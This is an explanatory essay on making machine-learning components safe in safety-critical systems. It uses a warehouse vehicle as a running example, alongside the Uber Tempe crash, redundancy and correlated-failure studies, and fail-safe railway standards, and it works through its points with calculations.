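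In the talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, describes a network that researchers trained to recognise six kinds of image and then tested on four unfamiliar kinds. The network represented many of the unfamiliar images so similarly to familiar ones that a novelty detector could not tell them apart. Dietterich says that larger and more varied training sets have greatly improved novelty detection, but that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

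Novelty detectors are also hard to test. Once engineers have photographs of an unusual object, they usually want to train the main model on them, and then the object is no longer novel. They can hold back some examples for testing, but have to assume that future surprises will resemble those examples. According to the National Academies, nobody can check this assumption before the system goes into use.

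Vehicles also need to know whether they are still within their operational design domain. If a learned component makes that judgement from camera images, it will sometimes be wrong, and designers have to trade missed departures against false alarms. Suppose low sun dazzles the warehouse camera for 10 hours in every 1,000. A domain detector recognises 99 percent of that time and wrongly raises the alarm during 5 percent of the rest:

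correct alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 hours
false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 hours

The alarm is false for about five sixths of the time it sounds, so a manager might be tempted to switch the detector off. The vehicle would also run for 6 minutes in low sun without an alarm. A light meter by the loading door would detect low sun without relying on learned perception.

### The accident in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 mph with one person behind the wheel to supervise.

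The NTSB found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² and takes half a second to react needs about 40 metres to stop from 45 mph, so the system had detected an object early enough for the car to stop.

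It did not slow down for her because it failed to predict that she would cross its path. Such a prediction depends partly on how an object is classified, since a car will probably stay in its lane while a pedestrian may walk across it. The investigators, as quoted by Streetsblog (2019), linked the failure to the changing classifications and found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

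The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking when that could only make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator instead. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a related feature called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator had been looking down at her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

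Late braking could still have helped. Suppose the car was already travelling at 39 mph (17.4 m/s) when 1.2 seconds remained, and its brakes took half a second to act:

distance left for braking = 17.4 × (1.2 − 0.5) ≈ 12.2 metres
impact speed = √(17.4² − 2 × 7 × 12.2) ≈ 11.5 m/s, or 26 mph

The car would have had less than half the energy on impact. Uber's reason for restricting braking was understandable, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause an accident behind it. But unreliable perception did harm both by misjudging the woman and by leading engineers, who expected false alarms, to weaken the response that might have protected her.

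Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, which the NTSB criticised for removing a layer of redundancy. The company made both systems available again after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), it also told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim about a situation its engineers by then knew about.

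NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The investigators expected a system under development to have limitations, but faulted Uber for not managing the resulting risk.

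### A sensor that does not recognise people

The most direct remedy is to control the emergency stop without the learned component. A laser scanner on the front of the warehouse vehicle measures how long light takes to return from objects ahead. A simple circuit can apply the brakes when anything reflects light from within 2 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error. The scanner doesn't have to distinguish a crouching worker from a box, so it needs no training data. Engineers can also list most of the ways it may fail, such as a dirty window or a jammed motor.

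The camera system would still help the vehicle slow down early and smoothly. If it missed somebody, the vehicle would stop abruptly, which could tip the load but would usually leave the person unharmed.

If the scanner scans a flat plane 20 centimetres above the floor, it will miss a worker leaning out from a ladder. It also cannot detect anyone behind a rack, and it will stop the vehicle for an empty cardboard box. A warehouse can probably tolerate these unnecessary stops, because 2 metres of floor is usually either clear or blocked. A car at 45 mph needs about 40 metres to stop, and on a city street there will often be somebody near the kerb within that distance. The car has to judge who is likely to step out, which again requires recognition.

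Designers should also check what an emergency brake depends on. In the self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied, the brake acts when a neural network finds an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake therefore does not respond to a person the network misses, even though it may look like a separate protective device.

### Slowing down when the camera system is unsure

Where designers have to rely on a learned component, it can at least output an estimate of its uncertainty. These estimates are calibrated if, for example, statements made with 99 percent confidence are true 99 percent of the time. The National Academies say that when a vehicle's vision system is uncertain about an object ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object.

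The warehouse vehicle's filter could use this by subtracting the possible error from the reported distance, and then allowing only a speed from which the vehicle can stop in what remains. For a person reported 3 metres away:

| Possible distance error | Floor the filter can rely on | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 2 m/s (top speed) |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m/s |
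| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m/s |

Lowering the vehicle's maximum speed when the camera system is unsure is better than using a fixed margin, because the vehicle isn't slowed the rest of the time. It would also have suited the situation in Tempe, where an unidentified object near the car's path was a good reason to slow down.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine the network's uncertainty with the operating conditions from their fault tree to produce a confidence score that changes as the car drives. They estimate the uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random and measuring how much its answers vary. Their software is a proof of concept, and experts supply its initial probabilities.

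Calibration does not help much with confident mistakes. Suppose the vehicle enters 500 aisles a day and the camera system reports each one clear with 99.9 percent confidence. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, an aisle it reports clear will be occupied once every two days on average. The vehicle may detect the person a moment later, but nothing makes it slow down until then. The camera system could also be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about people who are crouching.

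### What a statistical bound assumes

Engineers can bound the camera system's error rate by testing it. If it detects everyone in 3,000 separate encounters, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, because a worse system would probably have missed someone. But if only 15 of those encounters involved wheelchair users, they can be equally confident only that it misses fewer than about 18 percent of wheelchair users.

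Small trials therefore give weak bounds on failure rates. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that avoided pedestrians in all ten trials, despite noisy and delayed detections. Its filter used a 5-centimetre margin to allow for these and other errors. The result is encouraging, but ten successes are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26 percent. Dietterich suggests that an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway might be, for example, one death in 100 million hours. To demonstrate this from driving data alone, a company would need about 300 million hours without a death.

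Conformal prediction can turn test results into a margin. Suppose engineers measure 1,000 distance errors and sort them by size, and the 991st smallest is 0.5 metres. The next error then has at least a 99 percent chance of being no larger than 0.5 metres, whatever kind of network produced it. This guarantee requires the new case and the test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the new one could just as well have appeared anywhere among the others. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses this method to bound errors in predicting whether a camera-controlled machine will stay safe. The experiments used simulators, partly because real-world data rarely contain enough safety violations to learn from.

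Conditions at work can easily differ from those in the tests. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a model's error rate by weighting each input by how likely it is in use. Suppose the camera system misses 1 in 10,000 people who are standing and 1 in 5 who are crouching. If workers crouch in 1 of every 1,000 encounters:

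miss rate = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003

A manager then moves the best-selling goods to the bottom shelves, so that workers crouch in 1 of every 20 encounters:

miss rate = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.01

The miss rate is now more than 30 times as high, although nobody has changed the camera or the software. Bensalem and colleagues still argue for statistical guarantees, because they doubt that anyone can build a perfect model for a real application. That seems right, but such a guarantee needs a description of the conditions it covers, and somebody has to notice when those conditions change.

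The machine can itself change the situations it encounters. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes its guarantees as distributional rather than worst-case, and warns that they may fail if the robot's interactions with others change the distribution of situations. For example, warehouse workers who learn that the vehicle always slows down for them might start stepping out in front of it. More intervention is not always safer. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), one learned filter took over so often that the system broke its safety limits in 22 percent of 50 trials, compared with 2 percent for another learned filter and 46 percent with no filter.

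Some filters are designed to adapt to changes, such as the one in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts its threshold for taking over based on the prediction errors it observes. That could help if the warehouse camera system began to misjudge distances, since later and closer measurements would reveal the error. It would not help if a person stepped aside without the camera system ever detecting them. Dietterich points to a similar gap in accident records, where a car may record a safe distance and no problem if a pedestrian jumps out of the way.

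### Simpler surroundings

Designers can also make the camera system's task easier by keeping the aisles well lit and giving workers jackets that the system detects reliably. The National Academies note that a warehouse device can have reasonably predictable surroundings, while a self-driving car's surroundings are much less predictable. A company can test nearly every lighting condition in one building, but not on every road. Conditions in the warehouse can still change, though, because a visitor might arrive without a jacket or a supplier might change its packaging.

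A stronger restriction is to keep people and moving vehicles apart. Suppose each aisle has a gate, and each worker who enters takes a key from a panel beside it. The vehicle has no power in that aisle until every key is back in the panel. This protects a worker who is still inside when the gate closes, even if the camera system would have missed them. The switches and keys can still fail, but engineers know how to inspect such parts and build in redundancy.

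The company loses some deliveries. If workers need the aisle for 15 minutes in every hour, the vehicle makes about 22 trips an hour at full speed instead of 30. That is still slightly more than the 20 it would make if it were limited to 1 m/s. The arrangement works less well in a busy warehouse, where workers may need the aisles for most of the day.

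## Do redundant learned components fail independently?

A warehouse vehicle that shares aisles with people needs a way to detect them. If one learned camera system sometimes misses somebody, the company could fit three and combine their outputs by voting. Aircraft and spacecraft already use this kind of redundancy for sensors and computers. It works very well when the parts fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.

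### The case for voting

Voting is attractive for learned components because nobody has to list their internal failures. It doesn't matter why one camera system missed a person, as long as the other two detected them. NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) applies the middle-value method to a lander with three laser altimeters. Each altimeter reports to three flight computers through its own interface unit, and the computers first make sure they all hold the same three readings. The vote then handles a wrong reading the same way whether it came from a worn laser, poor installation or radiation damage.

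Suppose each of the warehouse vehicle's camera systems misses 1 person in 1,000, so that p = 0.001, and the vehicle brakes if at least two of the three report a person. If the systems fail independently:

chance that exactly two miss = 3 × p² × (1 − p)
chance that all three miss = p³
chance that the vote misses = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

If the vehicle meets 200 people a day, a single camera system misses one every 5 days, while the vote misses one about every four and a half years.

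Now suppose that a tenth of each system's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as low sun through the loading door:

shared misses = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
other misses by the vote = 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000002
chance that the vote misses ≈ 0.0001

The vote now misses somebody about every seven weeks. That is a tenth as often as one camera system, but more than 30 times as often as first calculated. Fitting five systems would not help much, because the shared misses would remain.

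Three copies of the same network would share far more than a tenth of their misses. Doran and Reif gave a trained network the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. Copies that receive the same image will therefore agree whether they are right or wrong, so a useful vote requires networks that differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that copies suit hardware because physical wear tends to make parts fail independently. But when a network misses crouching people, the cause is a flaw that all its copies share, not wear.

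### Why separately built systems fail together

Camera systems trained by three companies with no contact between them can still fail together, because some people are harder to detect than others. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this effect, which reliability researchers call the Eckhardt–Lee result.

Imagine that a very large number of teams each train a camera system. For any encounter with a person, the difficulty is the share of those systems that would miss them. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their systems miss the person is the difficulty squared. Averaging over all encounters gives:

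chance that both miss = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much the difficulty changes from one encounter to another. If every person were equally hard to detect, the variance would be zero and the two systems would fail independently. Otherwise it is positive, and the systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose 1 encounter in 100 involves somebody crouching, whom a camera system misses 9 percent of the time. It misses only 1 in 10,000 of the others:

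average difficulty = 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.001
chance that both miss = 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.00008

If the two systems failed independently, each missing 0.1 percent of people, they would both miss the same person one time in a million. They actually do so about 80 times as often. When one system misses somebody, that person is probably crouching, which raises the chance that the other system also misses them from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. A two-out-of-three vote would miss about 1 person in 4,400, compared with 1 in 330,000 if the systems failed independently.

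Nothing in this calculation requires the companies to share code, staff or photographs. Sharing any of those could make the overlap worse.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers argued about this long before they had to deal with learned components. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Its supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of that assumption. (This is the same Leveson who later developed STPA.)

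Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

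Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

Some pairs were much worse. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would be expected to fail together on less than one test. Instead, the Californian program failed all 323 tests that the Virginian one failed, so it would have been useless as a backup.

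Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of those two cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared mistakes.

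The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced one also made several of the same mistakes as others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misstating what the experiment had tested.

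They had tested whether versions fail independently, not whether having several versions helps. Littlewood and Rushby note that later results from the same researchers showed considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus aircraft have flown for a very long time with diverse flight-control software and apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse. It is therefore reasonable to expect some benefit from a second version, but not to calculate it by multiplying the two failure rates.

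### Measurements on learned models

Doran and Reif's experiment with handwritten digits shows the same pattern in small neural networks. They compared fully connected networks, which process all the pixels together, with convolutional networks, which detect small patterns across an image. The networks within each type differed in how precisely they stored numbers. The table gives the number of errors on the same 10,000 test images.

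| Pair of networks | Errors by each network alone | Same wrong answer from both | Most expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 160 and 151 | 112 | 2.4 |
| Two convolutional | 42 and 49 | 21 | 0.2 |
| One of each type | 160 and 42 | 19 | 0.7 |

Pairing different types of network reduced the overlap in errors. The two fully connected networks shared about three quarters of their errors, while the mixed pair, one fully connected and one convolutional, shared fewer than half of the convolutional network's errors. But the mixed pair still gave the same wrong answer almost 30 times as often as it would have if the two networks failed independently. The experiment is from 2020 and used a much easier task than finding people in a warehouse, so its exact rates mean little for a modern camera system.

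In a much larger study of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. The study also compared 349 models on 12,032 other questions, most with ten possible answers. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

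Buying models from different companies only partly helps. In the larger group, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. When both models in a pair were wrong, pairs with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer roughly 40 percent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for designers, who would normally choose the most accurate models available.

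Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Their figures therefore measure how often comparing the two answers would fail to reveal a shared error, not how often both models are wrong. The problem is harder for the warehouse camera systems because they report only "clear" or "occupied". If two systems both miss a person in the aisle, both report "clear", so comparing their answers never reveals the error.

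*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models failed independently, a majority would be right on about 95 percent of questions even if each model were right on only 70 percent.

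Correlated errors also make averaging less effective. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. If the three have errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were unrelated. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a usual range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

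These rates show that separate companies and different designs are not enough to establish independence, but they can't be carried over to a camera in a warehouse. The vehicle's designers would therefore have to measure how often their own systems miss the same person. To be 95 percent confident that the vote misses fewer than 3 people in a million, they would need about a million encounters without a miss, which would take nearly 14 years at 200 encounters a day. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the much lower failure rates that life-critical software requires.

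According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made software so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. Lower cost addresses part of the old objection to N-version programming, but all the versions can still contain the same mistake.

### Which differences help?

A difference between two systems helps only with failures that depend on that difference. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to make learned components dissimilar, including training data, type of model, inputs and hardware. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) also suggests giving the components different functions. The table applies these ideas to the warehouse vehicle.

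| What differs | Example | Failure it may prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Photographs from two separate collections | Wrong labels in one collection | Neither collection includes wheelchair users |
| Architecture | Two different types of network | A weakness in one type | Both types find crouching people hard |
| Sensor | An ordinary camera and a heat camera | Poor light | A pallet hides the person from both |
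| Task | One system finds people and the other finds empty floor | Unusual clothing or posture | Both systems use one dirty camera |
| Non-learned channel | A laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object | A failure to recognise a person | The person is outside the scanner's view |

Training redundant networks on different data can make their failures more independent, but splitting one collection between two networks leaves each with less data to learn from. Doran and Reif divided 60,000 images equally between two copies of a network and combined their outputs. The pair was right on 99.57 percent of the test images, compared with 99.58 percent for a single network trained on all the images. The variety gained from splitting the images roughly made up for the smaller training sets. Collecting a second set of data would be better if the company can afford it.

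Even datasets collected separately can share a definition. Delseny and colleagues point out that a dictionary may define a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. If the company asks three suppliers for a "pedestrian detector", all three may follow that definition and collect photographs of people walking.

Using different sensors and tasks helps more when it changes which people are hard to detect. The Eckhardt–Lee calculation assumed that the same encounters were hard for both systems. If the systems work differently, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether encounters that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The covariance can be negative if encounters that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other.

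Suppose the camera system misses 9 percent of crouching people, while the laser scanner misses 9 percent of people leaning out from ladders. Each group makes up 1 percent of encounters, and each device misses 1 in 10,000 of everybody else:

chance that both miss = 2 × 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0000002

Both devices miss the same person one-fifth as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though each misses about 1 person in 1,000. The benefit depends on each device missing a separate group of people. Both may miss a worker who is crouching on a ladder and so belongs to both groups.

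The systems must also stay separate before and after they make their judgements. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor method of removing false spikes from sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup. Three excellent camera networks would be of little use if one program supplied all their images and had accidentally cropped out the floor.

A more basic difficulty, which Delseny and colleagues identify, is that an equally capable non-learned backup may not exist, because engineers generally use machine learning for jobs that no conventional method does as well. But the backup doesn't always have to do the same job, as the laser scanner shows.

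### A complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby prove a useful result for pairs like the camera system and the scanner, where either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough that its designers might have got it completely right. They call it perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters, however long people used it. Then:

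chance that the system fails ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B is imperfect

The system can fail only if the camera system (A) fails and the scanner (B) is imperfect, because a perfect B would act whenever A did not. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is then at most the probability that A fails on a given occasion multiplied by the probability that B contains a flaw. They can multiply the two because B either contains a flaw or does not, whatever happens on that occasion. For example, a crouching person makes A more likely to fail but does not change whether B's design has a flaw.

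The idea came from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The limit was one failure in 1,000 demands. The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel could shut down the reactor.

The multiplication needs one correction. The people assessing a system do not know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about the channels may be connected. If the camera system fails in testing, an assessor may begin to wonder whether the engineers understood the requirements, and so trust the scanner less too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate amount, C, for anything that could defeat both channels. Using their example values for the warehouse vehicle:

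C = 0.00001
chance that the camera system misses a person = 0.001
chance that the scanner's design is imperfect = 0.01
chance that the vehicle misses a person ≤ 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

This gives at most 1 miss in 50,000 encounters, a fifth of the rate for the three-camera vote when a tenth of its failures are shared. Half of the total comes from C, so making the camera system ten times more accurate would cut the total by less than half. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue work on the problem of connected doubts in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

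The result is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, not a steady rate. Leaving C aside, there is a 99 percent chance that the scanner's design never fails. There is a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw, and the bound then allows it to miss everyone the camera system misses, which is one person every 5 days. If a company buys 1,000 vehicles of the same design, all of them could have the flaw.

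The claim of perfection is also easy to invalidate. The scanner misses people leaning out from ladders, so it does not protect people perfectly. It may perfectly meet a narrower requirement, to stop for anything in the flat plane it scans, but Littlewood and Rushby insist that the requirement must be the one that safety depends on. To meet that requirement, the designers would have to add a second scanner higher up or ban ladders while the vehicle is running. Hardware failures, such as a dirty scanner window, need a separate calculation.

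A learned component can serve as channel A, since the method needs only its failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to measure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 by testing, if the tests match real use. If workers start crouching more often and the camera system's miss rate rises to 1 in 100, the bound becomes about 1 in 9,000. The learned component could not serve as channel B, because nobody can credibly claim that a camera network will never miss anyone, and a single miss in testing would disprove the claim.

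### A planner, a checker and a fallback

Some vehicles use a version of the Simplex safety filter in which a checker examines a learned planner's whole plan and a fallback takes over if the checker rejects it. Morikawa and Matsubara cite Mobileye, a self-driving technology company whose approach includes rules to stop an automated driving system from producing outputs that would cause an accident. A calculation shows where this design is most likely to fail.

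Suppose the warehouse vehicle's planner steers as well as controlling speed. Its fallback pulls into the nearest empty bay, so that the vehicle does not block a narrow aisle. In a million encounters with people:

- The planner produces 1,000 unsafe plans. The checker passes 1 in 100 of them, so 10 go ahead.
- The fallback takes over for the other 990. It goes wrong 1 time in 1,000, which adds about 1 dangerous event.
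- The checker also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the safe plans, or about 20,000. The fallback goes wrong in about 20 of those cases.

Two thirds of the 31 dangerous events come from false alarms, which a better planner would do little to prevent. Designers could reduce the danger more by making the checker less prone to false alarms or the fallback safer, for instance by having the vehicle stop where it is.

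The figure of 1 in 100 also has to be measured on plans that the planner actually gets wrong. If a checker relies on the same camera system as the planner and so misses the same people, it might catch 99 percent of artificial errors in a test and still pass most real ones.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 Airbus A340 incident in which a checker was present but had no effect. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks, and the one that appeared healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one chosen could not send anything. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but another computer discarded that warning unless both control computers had failed. Two of the four engines stopped over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

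Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers ignored the separate warning to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended that the warning always reach the crew. For the warehouse vehicle, the equivalent would be to connect the laser scanner directly to the brakes, so that no program could rate the camera system as healthy and let it overrule the scanner.

### Does redundancy add too much complexity?

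Every extra part can fail, and so can whatever connects the parts. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even make a system less reliable. In the three-camera design, a fault that made the voter miss 1 person in 100,000 would more than quadruple the miss rate of three independent camera systems, but it would add only about a tenth to the miss rate of systems that share a tenth of their failures. The designers should probably worry about the shared failures first.

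Backups also have to take over at the right time. NASA compares two reliability calculations for a main computer with a backup. One assumes that the backup takes over after every failure, and the other allows for undetected failures. The first gives 62 percent higher reliability over a year. NASA adds that engineers usually assume built-in self-tests and similar checks detect fewer than half of all failures. Undetected failures are a serious problem for learned components, because a neural network that misses a person in a camera image is still running normally and would pass most self-tests.

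The choice of voting rule trades missed people against false alarms. Suppose the vehicle enters 500 aisles a day, nearly all of them empty, and each camera system falsely reports a person in 1 percent of the empty ones. If the false reports are independent and, as before, a tenth of the misses are shared, the options are as follows.

| Rule for braking | People missed | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|
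| One camera system | 1 in 1,000 | 5 a day |
| Any one of three reports a person | About 1 in 10,000 | 15 a day |
| At least two of three report a person | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 a week |

If the three systems failed independently, braking whenever any one of them reported a person would reduce misses to 1 in a billion. But when the systems share some failures, this rule misses almost as many people as the two-out-of-three vote and stops the vehicle about 100 times as often.

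The complexity objection is therefore fairly strong against a third camera system much like the first two, because the third system adds hardware, training and maintenance but may miss the same crouching worker. The objection is much weaker against the laser scanner, which adds one sensor and one simple circuit. A technician can test the sensor and circuit in a minute by putting a cardboard box in front of the vehicle.

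## Do failures that cannot be listed undermine safety by design?

Engineers can list most of the ways a laser scanner fails, so a technician can test the warehouse vehicle's scanner with a cardboard box, but nobody has such a list for the camera network. European railway engineers count a single part as safe in itself only if every plausible way it could fail is harmless. Applied strictly, this rule seems to exclude every learned component, because the failures of such components cannot be listed.

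### Fail-safe design on the railway

A system is **fail-safe** if it can enter or remain in a safe state when something fails. This definition comes from the 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling systems. The finished edition appeared in May 2026. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version, does not list the rules on the effects of faults among the main changes since 2018. Microchip's *System Design Approach*, a chip manufacturer's guide, describes the three kinds of fail-safety that the standard recognises.

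With **inherent fail-safety**, one component does the job alone, and none of its credible failure modes is hazardous. Microchip gives the example of an optocoupler, which passes a signal between two circuits as light and keeps them electrically apart. The separation depends on the barrier's material and the distance across it. Neither changes during the part's working life, so in normal conditions the barrier is extremely unlikely to fail dangerously.

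With **composite fail-safety**, at least two independent items do the same job, and the system takes the less cautious option only if they agree. On the warehouse vehicle, two camera systems would both have to report a clear aisle before the vehicle could move.

With **reactive fail-safety**, one item does the job while an independent second item watches for hazardous faults and forces the system into a safe state when it finds one. The second item can be slower and simpler, but a wrong output may then take effect for a short time before the system responds. Suppose a monitor takes 0.5 s to notice that the camera system has wrongly reported a clear aisle:

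floor needed = distance covered before the monitor reacts + stopping distance
= 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3 metres

The monitor therefore protects only people who are at least 3 metres away when the error begins.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains that use neural networks to detect obstacles. They concluded from the available performance data that a single detector based on machine learning cannot meet the hazard rates for safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four levels. They propose combining two detectors with a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either detector does. If the detectors give different distances, the voter uses the shorter one. The detectors must fail independently, which the researchers want to confirm with a statistical test. This condition is hard to meet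 because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) takes the reactive approach to trains moving around a yard. A monitor checks each sign the network recognises, which gives strong confidence that the recognised signs are correct. When the network misses a sign, the monitor has nothing to check, so the project relies on other measures, including a thorough description of the surroundings and systematic test cases. A monitor on the warehouse vehicle would have the same problem if it checked only the people the camera system reported.

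### The argument from unlisted failures

The argument against learned components has four steps:

1. A single item is inherently fail-safe only if all its credible failure modes are harmless.
2. To show that they are harmless, engineers need a complete list of them.
3. Nobody can make a complete list for a neural network.
4. Nobody can therefore show that a neural network is inherently fail-safe.

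Asking for a complete list of failures is reasonable for simple hardware. A relay's contacts can stick open or weld together, for example, and an engineer can work out what would happen in each case. EN 50129 has an annex on identifying the failure modes of such components.

It is also hard to deny that a network's failures are too numerous to list. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) write that learned components in machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars have so many possible outcomes that listing them all is nearly impossible.

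However, the argument excludes much more than neural networks. Microchip quotes a note in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which says that engineers cannot consider every effect within a single chip well enough to justify the highest safety level. Large conventional programs have a similar problem, though they at least have a specification and code that a person can read, so an engineer who finds a failure can usually trace its cause.

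Lists of possible accidents have also been incomplete for machines with no learned parts. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) gives the two Space Shuttle disasters as examples. Hot gas leaking past a seal damaged Challenger's external fuel tank, and insulating foam punctured Columbia's wing. In both cases, analysts had missed or underestimated how one part of the spacecraft could affect another.

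Dezfuli and colleagues suggest reserving part of the permitted risk for accidents that nobody has foreseen. Suppose the warehouse company will tolerate one serious injury per 1,000 vehicle-years, and experience with earlier vehicles suggests that unforeseen causes account for 0.6 of an injury over that time:

limit on calculated risk = tolerable risk − reserve
= 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 injuries per 1,000 vehicle-years

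If the hazard analysis predicts 0.5 injuries, the vehicle is not safe enough, even though 0.5 is less than 1. The company can reduce the reserve as it gains experience. This is a sensible way to treat an incomplete list, but the company has to base the size of the reserve on the record of similar systems. A company that retrains its camera network every month may never build a relevant record.

The argument shows only that a network cannot qualify by itself as an inherently fail-safe component. The system around the network could still be safe by design if the hazard is absent no matter what the network does.

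### What if every output is harmless?

Engineers want to know a component's failure modes so that they can find out whether any would cause harm. If every output the component can produce is harmless, none of its failure modes would, and engineers do not need to know what causes them.

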